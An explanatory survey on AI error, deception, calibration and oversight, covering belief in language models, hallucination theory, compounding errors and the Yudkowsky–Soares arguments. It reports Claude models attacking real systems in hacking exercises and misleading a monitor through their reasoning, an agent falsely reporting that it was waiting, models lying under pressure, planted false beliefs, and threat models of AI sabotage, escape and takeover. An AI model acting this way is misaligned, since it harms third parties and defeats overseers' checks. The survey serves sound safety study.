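# Whether highly capable AI systems can be mistaken or deceived, and what oversight can catch

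## What it means for an AI system to be mistaken, deceived or corrected

An AI system is mistaken when it holds a false belief, or produces a wrong output, that nobody set out to cause. It is deceived when someone deliberately causes a false belief or wrong output through its inputs, its training data or false claims about its situation. Error correction is any process that finds and fixes a wrong belief, output or action, whoever runs it. Oversight is the ability of people, with or without tools, to see what a system does and to stop or change it. Researchers disagree about how greater capability affects error, deception, correction and oversight. A more capable system might hold truer beliefs and be harder to fool, but it might also make errors that fewer people can spot.

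Most of the systems in this dispute are language models, programs that compute how probable each possible next word, or piece of a word, is in a given text. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example "New Orleans is in", after which a good model assigns "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. The model turns each word into a long list of numbers, and successive layers of computation change those lists, carrying information from earlier words to later ones. Developers first train the model on a large amount of existing text, then train it further to give answers that people rate highly. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to take an action, then reads the result and acts again. Before answering or acting, many models write a chain of thought, which is the text they produce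 while working on a problem.

### Whether a language model believes anything

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether language models can have beliefs. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words such as "knows" and "believes" tempt people to see these systems as more human than they are, when a bare language model only predicts sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein think this argument confuses a system's goal with its means. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, whatever those ancestors believed, yet people came to track the truth about many things. A program trained to predict text could likewise come to track what is true because that helps it predict. They call this a live hypothesis and allow that models may turn out not to track truth at all. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that carrying information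 is not enough for belief, which is a particular kind of state with its own standard of correctness.

A thinner notion of belief is enough for questions about error. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers uses the term "quasi-beliefs", which leaves open whether there is a genuine mind behind them. In this sense, a system believes something to the extent that it behaves as though it were true, consistently enough for an observer to predict what the system will do next. The evidence comes from the system's statements, the assumptions its actions depend on, and what researchers can read from its internal activity.

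A model's statements are the easiest evidence of its beliefs to collect. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's answer to a factual question as its belief if nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie and it gives the same answer when asked again. If the answers conflict, the benchmark records no belief.

Actions allow a stricter test of whether a model has beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases, in three different fields. One field was the party game Werewolf, where the model had to judge whether a given player was the hidden werewolf. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a vote or a bet. For each case, Smolin and Wilder inferred a single degree of belief from some of the model's answers and checked whether it predicted the rest. For highly capable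 models it ranked cases correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons, and for weak models it did much worse. So "belief" describes the stronger models better, at least for one-off decisions about a yes-or-no fact. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that the models believe anything. They also found, in the two models they checked, that about half of the variation in stated probabilities on the same case came from which chain of thought the model wrote, so a belief in this sense depends partly on the particular run.

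Reading internal activity usually means training a probe, a small separate program that uses only the numbers inside the model to predict whether the model treats a sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to working from a brain scan. They ask that whatever the probe finds be accurate, coherent, uniform across topics, and used by the model to produce its output. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a model can represent a fact without using it.

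*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three failures in which a small model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and yet chose that direction. The model had to move through a grid of walls to fetch a key and open a door. It was asked about the direction in a separate run from the move, so its answer shows that it could work out the fact, but not whether it used the fact when choosing. Over 3,194 decisions when the model reasoned before moving, its moves came to fit its decoded beliefs better, even though those beliefs became vaguer. The rate at which the probe identified the model's exact position fell from 35% to 13%. This is one model in a toy world, but it is enough to show that a wrong action is poor proof of a wrong belief.

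Deception is harder to identify in a chat model than in an agent, because there is less behavior to check. People catch liars when their actions contradict their words, but a model that only converses takes hardly any actions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that when two statements from such a model conflict, it is not obvious how to tell which one the model believes.

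### Four ways of getting it wrong

The simplest failure is lack of knowledge. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asks models for the colour of a kiosk on a certain Madrid street corner on April 1, 2026. A model that has never encountered that fact cannot work it out, however capable it is. If it answers confidently anyway and names the wrong colour, the answer is a hallucination, a plausible false statement that a language model presents as fact.

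Wrong inference from good evidence is a different kind of mistake, because the system has all the information it needs. One problem in the same test is to take the third decimal digit of √867, multiply it by √456 and round the result to a whole number. Since √867 is 29.4448…, the digit is 4 and the answer is 85. A system that first rounds the root to 29.445 takes the digit to be 5 and gets 107.

A system can also be wrong about its own situation. In 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. They had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the internet open. In its first account, on July 30, Anthropic attributed the attacks to the models' false belief. It retracted this in part in a later, much longer assessment, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude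 believed based only on what Claude said it believed. The company now describes some of the conduct as biased reasoning, in which the models read evidence selectively to favour an action already under way.

Someone can deceive a model by training it on false documents. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a model on tens of thousands of invented documents in which cakes are baked at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. They tested whether the falsehood spread beyond direct questions, for instance into code for a smart oven, whether it survived argument, and whether the model's internal representation of it resembled that of real knowledge. Plausible falsehoods often passed all three tests. Absurd ones held up less well. For example, a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but identified it as false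 when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

In the hacking exercises, the models received false instructions because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the exercises, so they were mistaken rather than deceived. If the same instructions had come from someone who knew they were false, the models would have been deceived, but nothing would have looked different to them. The distinction still matters because a deceiver can search for a lie that works and remove the evidence against it.

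In all four failures, the system itself is wrong about something. A system that knows the truth and misleads people is not mistaken, and better knowledge does not stop it from misleading them. Ren and colleagues define lying as stating something that differs from one's belief, intending the listener to accept it as true. They pressured models to lie, for instance by asking for a press statement that the facts did not support. Models trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87 across 27 models) and were, if anything, less honest (−0.60). Those models date from early 2025 or before, and the honesty figure may have changed since, but the point that a system can have accurate beliefs and still be dishonest does not depend on that figure.

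### Confidence and calibration

Calibration is the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, each with 90% confidence. It is well calibrated if 90 are right, and overconfident by 20 percentage points if 70 are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 models, most now superseded, stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and tended to be underconfident on easy ones.

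Formally, a system is perfectly calibrated when, for every confidence level *c*, the answers it gives at that level are correct with probability *c*. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes, a system can meet this definition by attaching its overall accuracy to every answer, which gives no hint of which answers are wrong. In the example above, such a system would report 70% confidence for each of the hundred answers.

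Another system also gets 70 of 100 answers right, but it states 98% confidence on fifty answers, of which 49 are right, and 42% on the other fifty, of which 21 are right. Like the system that always states 70%, it is perfectly calibrated, but a person who checks only the fifty answers with lower confidence will find 29 of the 30 errors. The Brier score reflects this advantage. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. The score is 0.25 for the system that always states 90%, 0.21 for the one that always states 70% and 0.13 for the one that states 98% or 42%.

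ffrench-Constant and colleagues used this score on 15 models and stress that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. That contrast is thin, since the two models in question both scored 0.103. The spread across the rest is more telling: five of the 15 did worse than a system would by guessing at random among four options and stating 25% each time. Poor calibration need not mean that the information is missing, either. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models carry a well-calibrated internal estimate of their own accuracy, almost unrelated to the confidence they put into words.

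### Where an error can be caught

The system itself has the first chance to catch a mistake. It may notice a contradiction while it works, or compare several attempts at the same problem. Comparing attempts exposes errors that vary between them (variance) but not errors that repeat every time (bias). One of the Claude models in the hacking exercises eventually realised that its target was real and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the run from earlier points, the model continued the attack on most replays, so it may have stopped by chance the first time.

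A person can approve or refuse an action before it takes effect, but there is a risk of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should doubt it. A formal proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, can reject a faulty proof before anyone relies on it. A monitor, a program that is often another model, can read a system's actions or chain of thought and flag or block some of them. Anthropic's exercises ran without the safeguards against hacking that its released models have. When the company tried its new blocking monitors on the recorded incidents, they reliably caught the behaviour.

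Someone can interrupt a system while it is working. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, long enough for someone to intervene, but Anthropic discovered the attacks only later, by searching its records. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed a fourth, from January 2026. The company then expanded the search to about 481 million transcripts. Monitoring after the event can also fail. One monitor that Anthropic tested missed the most serious incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated.

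An audit is a planned search for unreported faults in a system, before or after its release. Nothing in Anthropic's pre-release audits had indicated misconduct this severe. The company had never run a test in which a hacking exercise had no solution within its bounds and showed signs of being both simulated and real.

Each of these checks can let a fault through (a missed error) or flag something harmless (a false alarm). Making a check more sensitive usually reduces missed errors but increases false alarms, which can far outnumber real faults when those are rare. Suppose a monitor reads a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and that it catches 95 of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones. It then raises about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Anthropic's wide search showed a similar pattern. The first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts,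 and after a second pass by Claude, the only incidents of that severity were the four already known.

### The disagreement, and the evidence that bears on it

Does greater capability make an AI system's beliefs more accurate and harder to manipulate? Which of the remaining errors can people and their tools still catch? *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, an essay on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a false belief is hard to maintain in a smart AI, because evidence of the truth is everywhere and the AI will find it using the same skills that make it useful. Others expect errors to persist at every level of capability, because more capable systems take on harder problems and can also use their reasoning skills to explain evidence away.

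No single kind of evidence settles this question. Arguments show what follows if capable systems work in a certain way, but not whether actual systems work that way. Mathematical models make the assumptions exact, so a reader can see which one a result depends on, but the results hold only where those assumptions do. In controlled experiments, researchers can change one thing and watch the effect, though only with the AI models available at the time and on tasks they chose themselves. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may also change the behaviour they are measuring. An in-depth investigation of an incident proves that something can happen outside the laboratory and often shows how, but not how frequently. Incident records cover more cases but omit errors that nobody noticed. Studies of the checks themselves can measure how many errors are missed, because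 the researchers planted the errors or already knew the right answers. These studies therefore don't cover the kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

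## Arguments about whether greater intelligence brings truer beliefs

In the online supplement to their 2025 book, on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares ask what it would take to make an AI believe that the Earth is flat. It might be easy with a weak system, because a developer could train it on texts in which only flat-Earthers discuss the planet's shape. They grant that this might produce a version of ChatGPT that really held the belief, but they expect the belief to fail as the system gets better at prediction, because so much else depends on the Earth's shape. Eratosthenes measured the planet more than two thousand years ago with shadows and a little trigonometry. At noon on midsummer's day, the sun was directly over Syene, in southern Egypt, but cast shadows at an angle of about a fiftieth of a circle in Alexandria, to the north, so the Earth's circumference had to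 be about 50 times the distance between the two cities. A developer who wanted to preserve the false belief would have to keep the system from learning about shadows, trigonometry, tides and hurricanes, which would ruin it for most other purposes.

The argument also holds that the world is too big for a stored list of facts, so a system that predicts it well needs general machinery for noticing surprises, forming hypotheses and testing them. Such a system might notice that the distances between three cities do not fit a flat triangle, and look for the reason. It would use the same machinery on a belief that a developer had planted. Even a discrepancy far smaller than those in a flat-Earth theory can be enough to expose an error. In the late nineteenth century, physicists worried about a tiny mismatch between Mercury's orbit and Newton's theory, and it later helped Einstein work out that the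 theory was wrong.

Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a distant civilisation with a deep understanding of minds could build a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at almost every mental task) that believes the Earth is flat. They doubt only that people could do so with anything like today's methods. Their claim is also about sustaining a false belief, whereas a deceiver may need the belief to last only a few hours.

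The argument works best for facts like the shape of the Earth, on which thousands of observations depend. *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*, an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, points out that a penny on Earth pulls slightly on the Moon, so in a sense every event leaves traces everywhere. But most of these traces are too weak to measure. The colour of the Madrid kiosk, for instance, affects almost nothing that a language model will ever read. Who sent an instruction, who owns a server, and whether a company gave permission for a test are facts between these extremes, and they are the kind that matter most to someone deceiving an AI agent. Each has a handful of visible consequences, and a deceiver can forge several of them. The planted-document experiments described earlier are consistent with this, since plausible falsehoods lasted better than absurd ones.

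More intelligence also can't make up for missing evidence. The blogger titotal examined Yudkowsky's old claim that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame. At 30 frames a second, the apple falls about two centimetres between the first frame and the third, and Einstein's theory changes that distance by less than the width of an atom. Yudkowsky claimed only that the theory would be one hypothesis under consideration, perhaps not the leading one, and that could be true. But the system would need other observations to find out that the theory was right.

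### Whether an AI could tell that it is in the real world

Some AI researchers have hoped to make an AI safer by giving it a false belief. They would train it in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat this until it could never be sure it had reached the real world. It might then behave well there, for fear that its makers were still watching from outside. In *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares give three reasons why a superintelligence would not be fooled.

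One argument that a highly capable AI could tell the real world from a simulation is that reality is large and detailed enough to explain where the AI came from. It contains far more computing power than the AI needs to run, and its physics could produce the primates who built the AI, whereas the rules of the computer game Minecraft could not. Another argument is that the real world reacts in ways that are hard to fake. Suppose the AI makes a brilliant stock trade, and people make a billion trades over the next day. The AI's operators could easily generate a billion dumb trades, but not the ones a whole market of people would make in response to that particular trade. Finally, the laws of physics are simple enough to look like those of a complete world, while a simulated environment looks more like a video game with an AI attached.

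In footnotes to the page, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a superintelligence might still wonder whether beings outside physics are simulating the whole universe, or whether older AIs elsewhere might judge its conduct. They argue that it would have no particular reason to think any of them wanted it to be kind to people. This argument addresses how the AI would act given its uncertainty, but doesn't remove the uncertainty.

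All three reasons assume that the AI can observe a great deal of the world, and the stock-market test works only after the AI has already acted on real people. An agent at a command line sees little besides the text that its commands return. This doesn't undermine Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion, which is about superintelligence, but it limits what that conclusion implies for weaker systems. They also note that current AIs can often tell when someone is testing them. But an AI must also recognise when a situation is real, and a system that took every situation for a test would fail at this even though it identified every test correctly. To the extent that the Claude models in the 2026 hacking exercises believed they were in a simulation, the belief made them less careful, which is the opposite of the proposal's intended effect.

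### Learning from failure

People learn to do things largely by failing at them. Surgeons need practice as well as reading, and much of what their textbooks contain came from somebody trying something and recording how it went. If AI systems also learn this way, a superintelligence that attempts something radically new will have no record to learn from, and some of its first attempts will go wrong. There are also always harder problems, and a system that has mastered one kind of task moves on to tasks at the edge of its new ability, so its error rate on the work it does need not fall.

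This argument holds even if AI becomes highly capable. A system could outperform people at everything they do and still fail at tasks no person could attempt. Its errors would then occur in work that people cannot follow, so nobody could point them out in time.

One reply is that written knowledge saves people from repeating each other's failures, which is the main reason for having schools and libraries. The existing record may also imply much about things nobody has tried, and a system that had absorbed all of it could succeed at many of them the first time. Nobody knows how much practical skill can be learned from the written record.

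A stronger reply is that mistakes would almost disappear above some very high level of intelligence, because the system could make them in simulation instead. A simulation of a million identical particles, for example, takes far less data to fit than a model with a million independent parts, because the particles all obey one rule with the same few parameters. The system could then fit a model that needs less computation to the results, and work upwards from atoms to molecules, cells, people and societies. The one exception, on this view, is that a system can't simulate a more intelligent system without in effect building it.

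A simulator needs few parameters when the parts it models are alike and the rules are known, but it may still need a lot of computation. Each step up to a higher level replaces the detailed simulation with an approximation that may leave out something important. A wrong rule in the simulator would produce the same error on every run, so more practice there would not expose it. To find the error, the system would have to test its predictions against the real world, and some of them would fail.

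A different reply accepts that errors will persist but denies that they help the weaker side in a conflict. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was wrong, but mistakes of that kind do not give chimpanzees a chance against humans. The outcome of a conflict depends on whether the stronger side errs on the problems it needs to solve to win, and those may be well within its ability.

### Limits on what any system can predict

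No amount of learning removes all ignorance. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) starts from chaotic systems, in which a small uncertainty grows exponentially. Weather is the usual example. After about ten days, forecasts from large simulations are worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. Better measurements help surprisingly little. In pinball, according to *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence*, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold at each collision. If uncertainty grows by a factor *g* per collision, then measuring the starting position *F* times more precisely extends the forecast by log *F* / log *g* collisions. For pinball, measuring a million times more precisely adds between eight and nine collisions.

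Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable too, which would make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts such limits but argues that an AI could still outsmart humanity. A reader's reply in the discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* suggests that a capable planner would get around these limits by choosing plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things.

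Chaos limits knowledge more than it produces false beliefs. A well-calibrated system asked about rain in three weeks would give the historical frequency, and it would not be mistaken. Acting on such forecasts would still sometimes turn out badly, so a system can do harm by bad luck even when its beliefs are as good as the evidence allows.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the assumption, made throughout the dispute so far, that intelligence is a quantity a system has more or less of. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. There are a vast number of both and no neutral way to weight them, so two equally reasonable weighting schemes might give the same system very different overall scores.

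Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to remain "strange intelligence", far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Even within a field, they expect it to combine exceptional insight with errors that few people would make. Their main example is the image classifier, a program that labels pictures. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the classifier reliably mislabels it. Critics have taken this as proof that classifiers understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that people lack general intelligence. They cite experiments by Ilyas and colleagues which suggest that the errors arise because the classifier responds consistently to real features of the image that people cannot see.

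On this view, a bizarre mistake is weak evidence about a system's other abilities, and a system with an excellent test score may still make such mistakes. The second possibility is a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, since it suggests that a system could improve across most fields and keep a blind spot in one. They could answer that a mind good enough at noticing surprises would find its blind spots too. The comparison with illusions partly allows for this. In the best-known illusions, two lines of equal length look unequal even to someone who has measured them. Measuring corrects the belief but not the perception, and it helps only people who had a reason to measure the lines.

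AI researchers more often call the pattern "jagged intelligence", a phrase that the economist Joshua Gans credits to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) proposes that one source is the uneven learning of intermediate skills. In a small artificial task, a network had to predict the category of the next board in a series, which required sums it had not been taught directly. It picked up the sums unevenly while learning to predict, which explained some but not all of its failures. If large models learn their intermediate skills in the same incidental way, a high average score could hide similar gaps, but a toy task can't show how common they are.

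Test scores give some support to the simpler picture of a single scale. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one number per model predicts its scores on 39 benchmarks very well. Epoch AI also found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, not much below the 0.79 within a category. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, also found strong positive correlations across 39 models and 14 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that such correlations are partly inflated by comparing models released years apart, which differ on almost any task.

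These results show that models which do better on one test tend to do better on others, so the single scale is good evidence that ordinary errors become rarer together as models improve. It is weak evidence about whether the remaining errors resemble human ones, because a correlation depends only on differences between models. If every model failed at some task that children find easy, the correlations would be unaffected.

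### Errors that accumulate over long tasks

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, all of which must be right, and a system gets each step wrong 1% of the time. Its chance of finishing without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A system that errs on only 0.1% of steps would complete the same task about 90% of the time. But people give more reliable systems longer tasks, and over 1,000 steps the better system's chance of success is again about 37%. For a small error rate *p* and *N* steps, the chance of success is close to e^(−*pN*), so making a task ten times as long offsets the benefit of a tenfold reduction in the error rate.

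Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found roughly this pattern in tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete by how long a person would need to do them. The agents' success rates fell on longer tasks about as they would if each agent had a fixed chance of failing for every minute a person would need. At that fixed rate, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Ord took this as indirect evidence that the agents of that time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

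The multiplication is valid only if the first error ruins the task. People constantly make errors and carry on, and *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that monitoring their own work lets them recover from compounding errors even where a machine is better at each individual step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple model of how much this could help. An agent's run is either clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. After 100 steps, about 10% of runs have avoided irreversible failure if the agent never repairs anything, compared with about 60% if it has a 25% chance of repairing a contaminated run at each step.

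Repairing errors makes a large difference here, but the risk of failure still compounds. At the same rates, only about 1% of runs would last 1,000 steps, because a small, constant share of the remaining runs fails at each step. To avoid this compounding entirely, the agent would have to become less likely to fail as the task went on.

To some extent agents do. Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data using a formula that lets the failure rate change during a task, and found that the rate falls for every model. He compares this to large, long-lived mammals, which have so many cells that they would be expected to die young of cancer, but probably survive because they correct errors better. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and withdrew his assumption of a constant rate. An agent's chance of success on a task of length *t* is 0.5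 to the power (*t*/*T*)^*k*, where *T* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A *k* of 1 means a constant failure rate, and lower values mean that the rate falls faster. Ord gives a *k* of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, which implies the following success rates.

| Task length | Constant failure rate (*k* = 1) | AI agents (*k* ≈ 0.6) | People (*k* ≈ 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
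| One tenth of *T* | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| *T* | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times *T* | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

People would therefore do much better than agents with the same *T* on very long tasks and much worse on short ones. Self-correction could explain the human advantage, but Ord had already noted another explanation in his first paper. A mixture of people with different abilities, or of tasks with different difficulty, produces a falling failure rate even if nobody corrects any errors. Among the models in the data, which ran up to Claude Opus 4.5, *k* hardly changed as capability grew, and the gains came from a lower failure rate throughout the task. This doesn't show whether self-correction improved, since in Wang and colleagues' model better self-correction also lowers the failure rate throughout.

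Records of individual runs give more direct evidence that agents can miss their own mistakes. Wang and colleagues retell one in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Wang and colleagues also analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response ever removed the error. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) similarly concludes that agents fail at long tasks because they rarely catch or reverse an early mistake, not because they make mistakes more often.

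Wang and colleagues looked only at failures, so their sample leaves out runs in which an agent recovered from its mistake, and a language model did the labelling. The 72% figure still bears closely on the flat-Earth argument, because evidence of the truth was usually available, as Yudkowsky and Soares would predict, but these agents did not use it. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that more capable systems will be better at using evidence. In *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025), they agree that building a moon rocket takes long chains of thought with a very low error rate, and that hallucinations hold AI back. They say that someone will eventually build more reliable systems, but that they do not know whether this will take one clever trick or a whole new design.

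### Why truer beliefs need not mean less danger

A system can give a wrong answer even when it knows better. The same page on hallucinations explains why a model asked for a legal brief may invent court cases. Training on text rewards a model for writing what a lawyer would write. Real briefs contain citations and almost never admit that the lawyer doesn't know the case law, so an invented citation resembles a real brief more than "I don't know" does. More knowledge reduces the number of cases the model has to invent, but it does not change what the training rewarded.

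Yudkowsky and Soares think the reasons to expect an AI to have accurate beliefs are also reasons for alarm. An AI that can notice obstacles and find ways around them might cut a middleman out of a delivery network to save money, and it could use the same skill to avoid the people checking its work. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* adds that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would still be lethal, because keeping people healthy and free is not an efficient way to produce truths. Richard Loosemore's *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* disputes part of this view, arguing that it is inconsistent to suppose an AI could be intelligent enough to be unstoppable and yet hold absurd beliefs about what benevolence requires.

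Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* describes three ways that capability raises the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend. More capable systems can do more reasoning that nobody can read, so one is more likely to end up working against its developers without their noticing. People will also use such systems more and give them more freedom, with fewer checks. And a more capable system is more likely to succeed if it tries to sabotage safety research, escape control or take power.

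Accurate beliefs directly help with the last of these, because a saboteur needs to understand the security it has to get past. The second is less obviously connected with error. People check an AI's work mainly because it makes mistakes, so a falling error rate gives them a good reason to stop checking. Ordinary accidents would then be rarer, but a deliberate act or a rare and strange mistake may go further before anyone notices it.

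The essay also gives rough estimates of the risk if a company makes no special effort against hidden misalignment. The risk is equivalent to a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover for AI systems that triple the speed of AI research, about 5% for systems that make it ten times as fast, and 25% for systems just able to do all of the research themselves. These are one researcher's guesses, which the essay describes as very uncertain and quite sensitive to how the systems turn out. The estimated risk rises a hundredfold as the systems become more capable, though they would presumably be making fewer factual errors.

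## Mathematical models of error, deception and the value of correction

The dispute over whether intelligence leads to truer beliefs does not settle how much evidence a system needs, or what it should do when it cannot get more. Mathematical models can give exact answers to these questions if their assumptions hold. Researchers have used such models to study facts a system has never seen and the reasons a system has to let people correct it. Ordinary probability theory covers evidence that someone may have faked.

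### Why language models invent facts

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that training a model only on true statements is not enough to prevent hallucination. The proof shows that a well-calibrated model that is bad at judging whether a given statement is valid must also make errors when it writes statements itself.

To set up the judging task, divide all plausible statements into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. Half the time, draw a statement from the same source as the training text, which is all true. The other half, pick one at random from *E*. Any language model can do the judging, because it gives every text a probability. Count its verdict as "valid" if that probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors, and as "error" otherwise. Then

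error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

The last term, *δ*, measures one kind of miscalibration: the gap between the share of real text to which the model assigns a probability above the cut-off and the share of its own output to which it does so. Initial training on text usually makes *δ* small, because if *δ* were large, the model could predict text better just by scaling all its probabilities above the cut-off up or down.

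A model can fail the judging task by giving a false statement a probability above the cut-off. That statement appears in the task with probability 1/(2|*E*|), but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|*E*|, so the error occurs at least twice as often in the model's writing as in the task. A model can also fail by giving true statements probabilities below the cut-off. If these statements make up 30% of real text, then 30% of a calibrated model's output also falls below the cut-off. True statements can fill only a little of that 30%, since each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so nearly all the rest is false.

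If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training data, a model with no other information about it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, so it writes a wrong date 364 times out of 365. Each date's probability is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model classifies them all as errors and gets half of the judging task wrong. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, almost exactly the actual rate.

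A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the facts that appear only once in a training set to estimate how many are missing, which nobody can count directly. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, about a fifth of future sightings will be of new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model just after its initial training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. These unavoidable errors are about facts the model never saw, and the facts seen once are used only to estimate the error rate.

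The exact bound subtracts *δ*, 2/|*E*| and (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* from that 20%, where |*E*| is now the number of wrong answers to each question and *N* is the number of training examples. For a perfectly calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% with a million examples and 18% with a hundred million. For national capitals, which appear in the data many times, the guaranteed minimum is zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

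Greater capability removes some errors, but not those caused by missing information. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and found one. Language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters difficult, and reasoning gets around the problem. A system could search the web for a birthday missing from its training data, but some birthdays aren't online either.

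A system can always answer "I don't know", so Kalai and colleagues describe hallucination as inevitable only for base models, which have had only the initial training. A program with a database of answers and a calculator, which answered "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. It would be badly miscalibrated in the sense of *δ*, because its output would look nothing like ordinary text, but the confidence it stated in its answers could still be perfectly calibrated. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likewise says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer them.

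Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, extended an earlier version of the theory by Kalai and Vempala (2024). They found that giving up calibration doesn't help a model avoid hallucination if it still produces statements outside its training data. More data alone doesn't help such a model either. Their result assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If at most *K* of the |*U*| unseen statements are true, any new statement the model makes has at most a *K*/|*U*| chance of being true, which is tiny.

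This assumption suits the colour of a kiosk in Madrid, but not the shape of the Earth, which a system can work out from other facts, or the sum of two numbers that never appeared together in training. The theorems and the flat-Earth argument are compatible because they apply to different kinds of fact. Experiments also support the link between new facts and hallucination. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), Miao and Kearns varied the novelty of the training data in simulations and report that hallucination changed as Kalai and Vempala had predicted.

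### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Training after the initial stage could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers compete on reward guessing instead, because most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% confident in an answer earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Nine of the ten influential tests they examined used this kind of grading.

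Some school exams discourage guessing by subtracting points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses *L* points and the chance of being right is *p*, a guess earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) points on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 3, a guess at 30% confidence loses 1.8 points on average, and a model should answer only if it is more than 75% confident. With penalties of 1 and 9, the thresholds are 50% and 90%.

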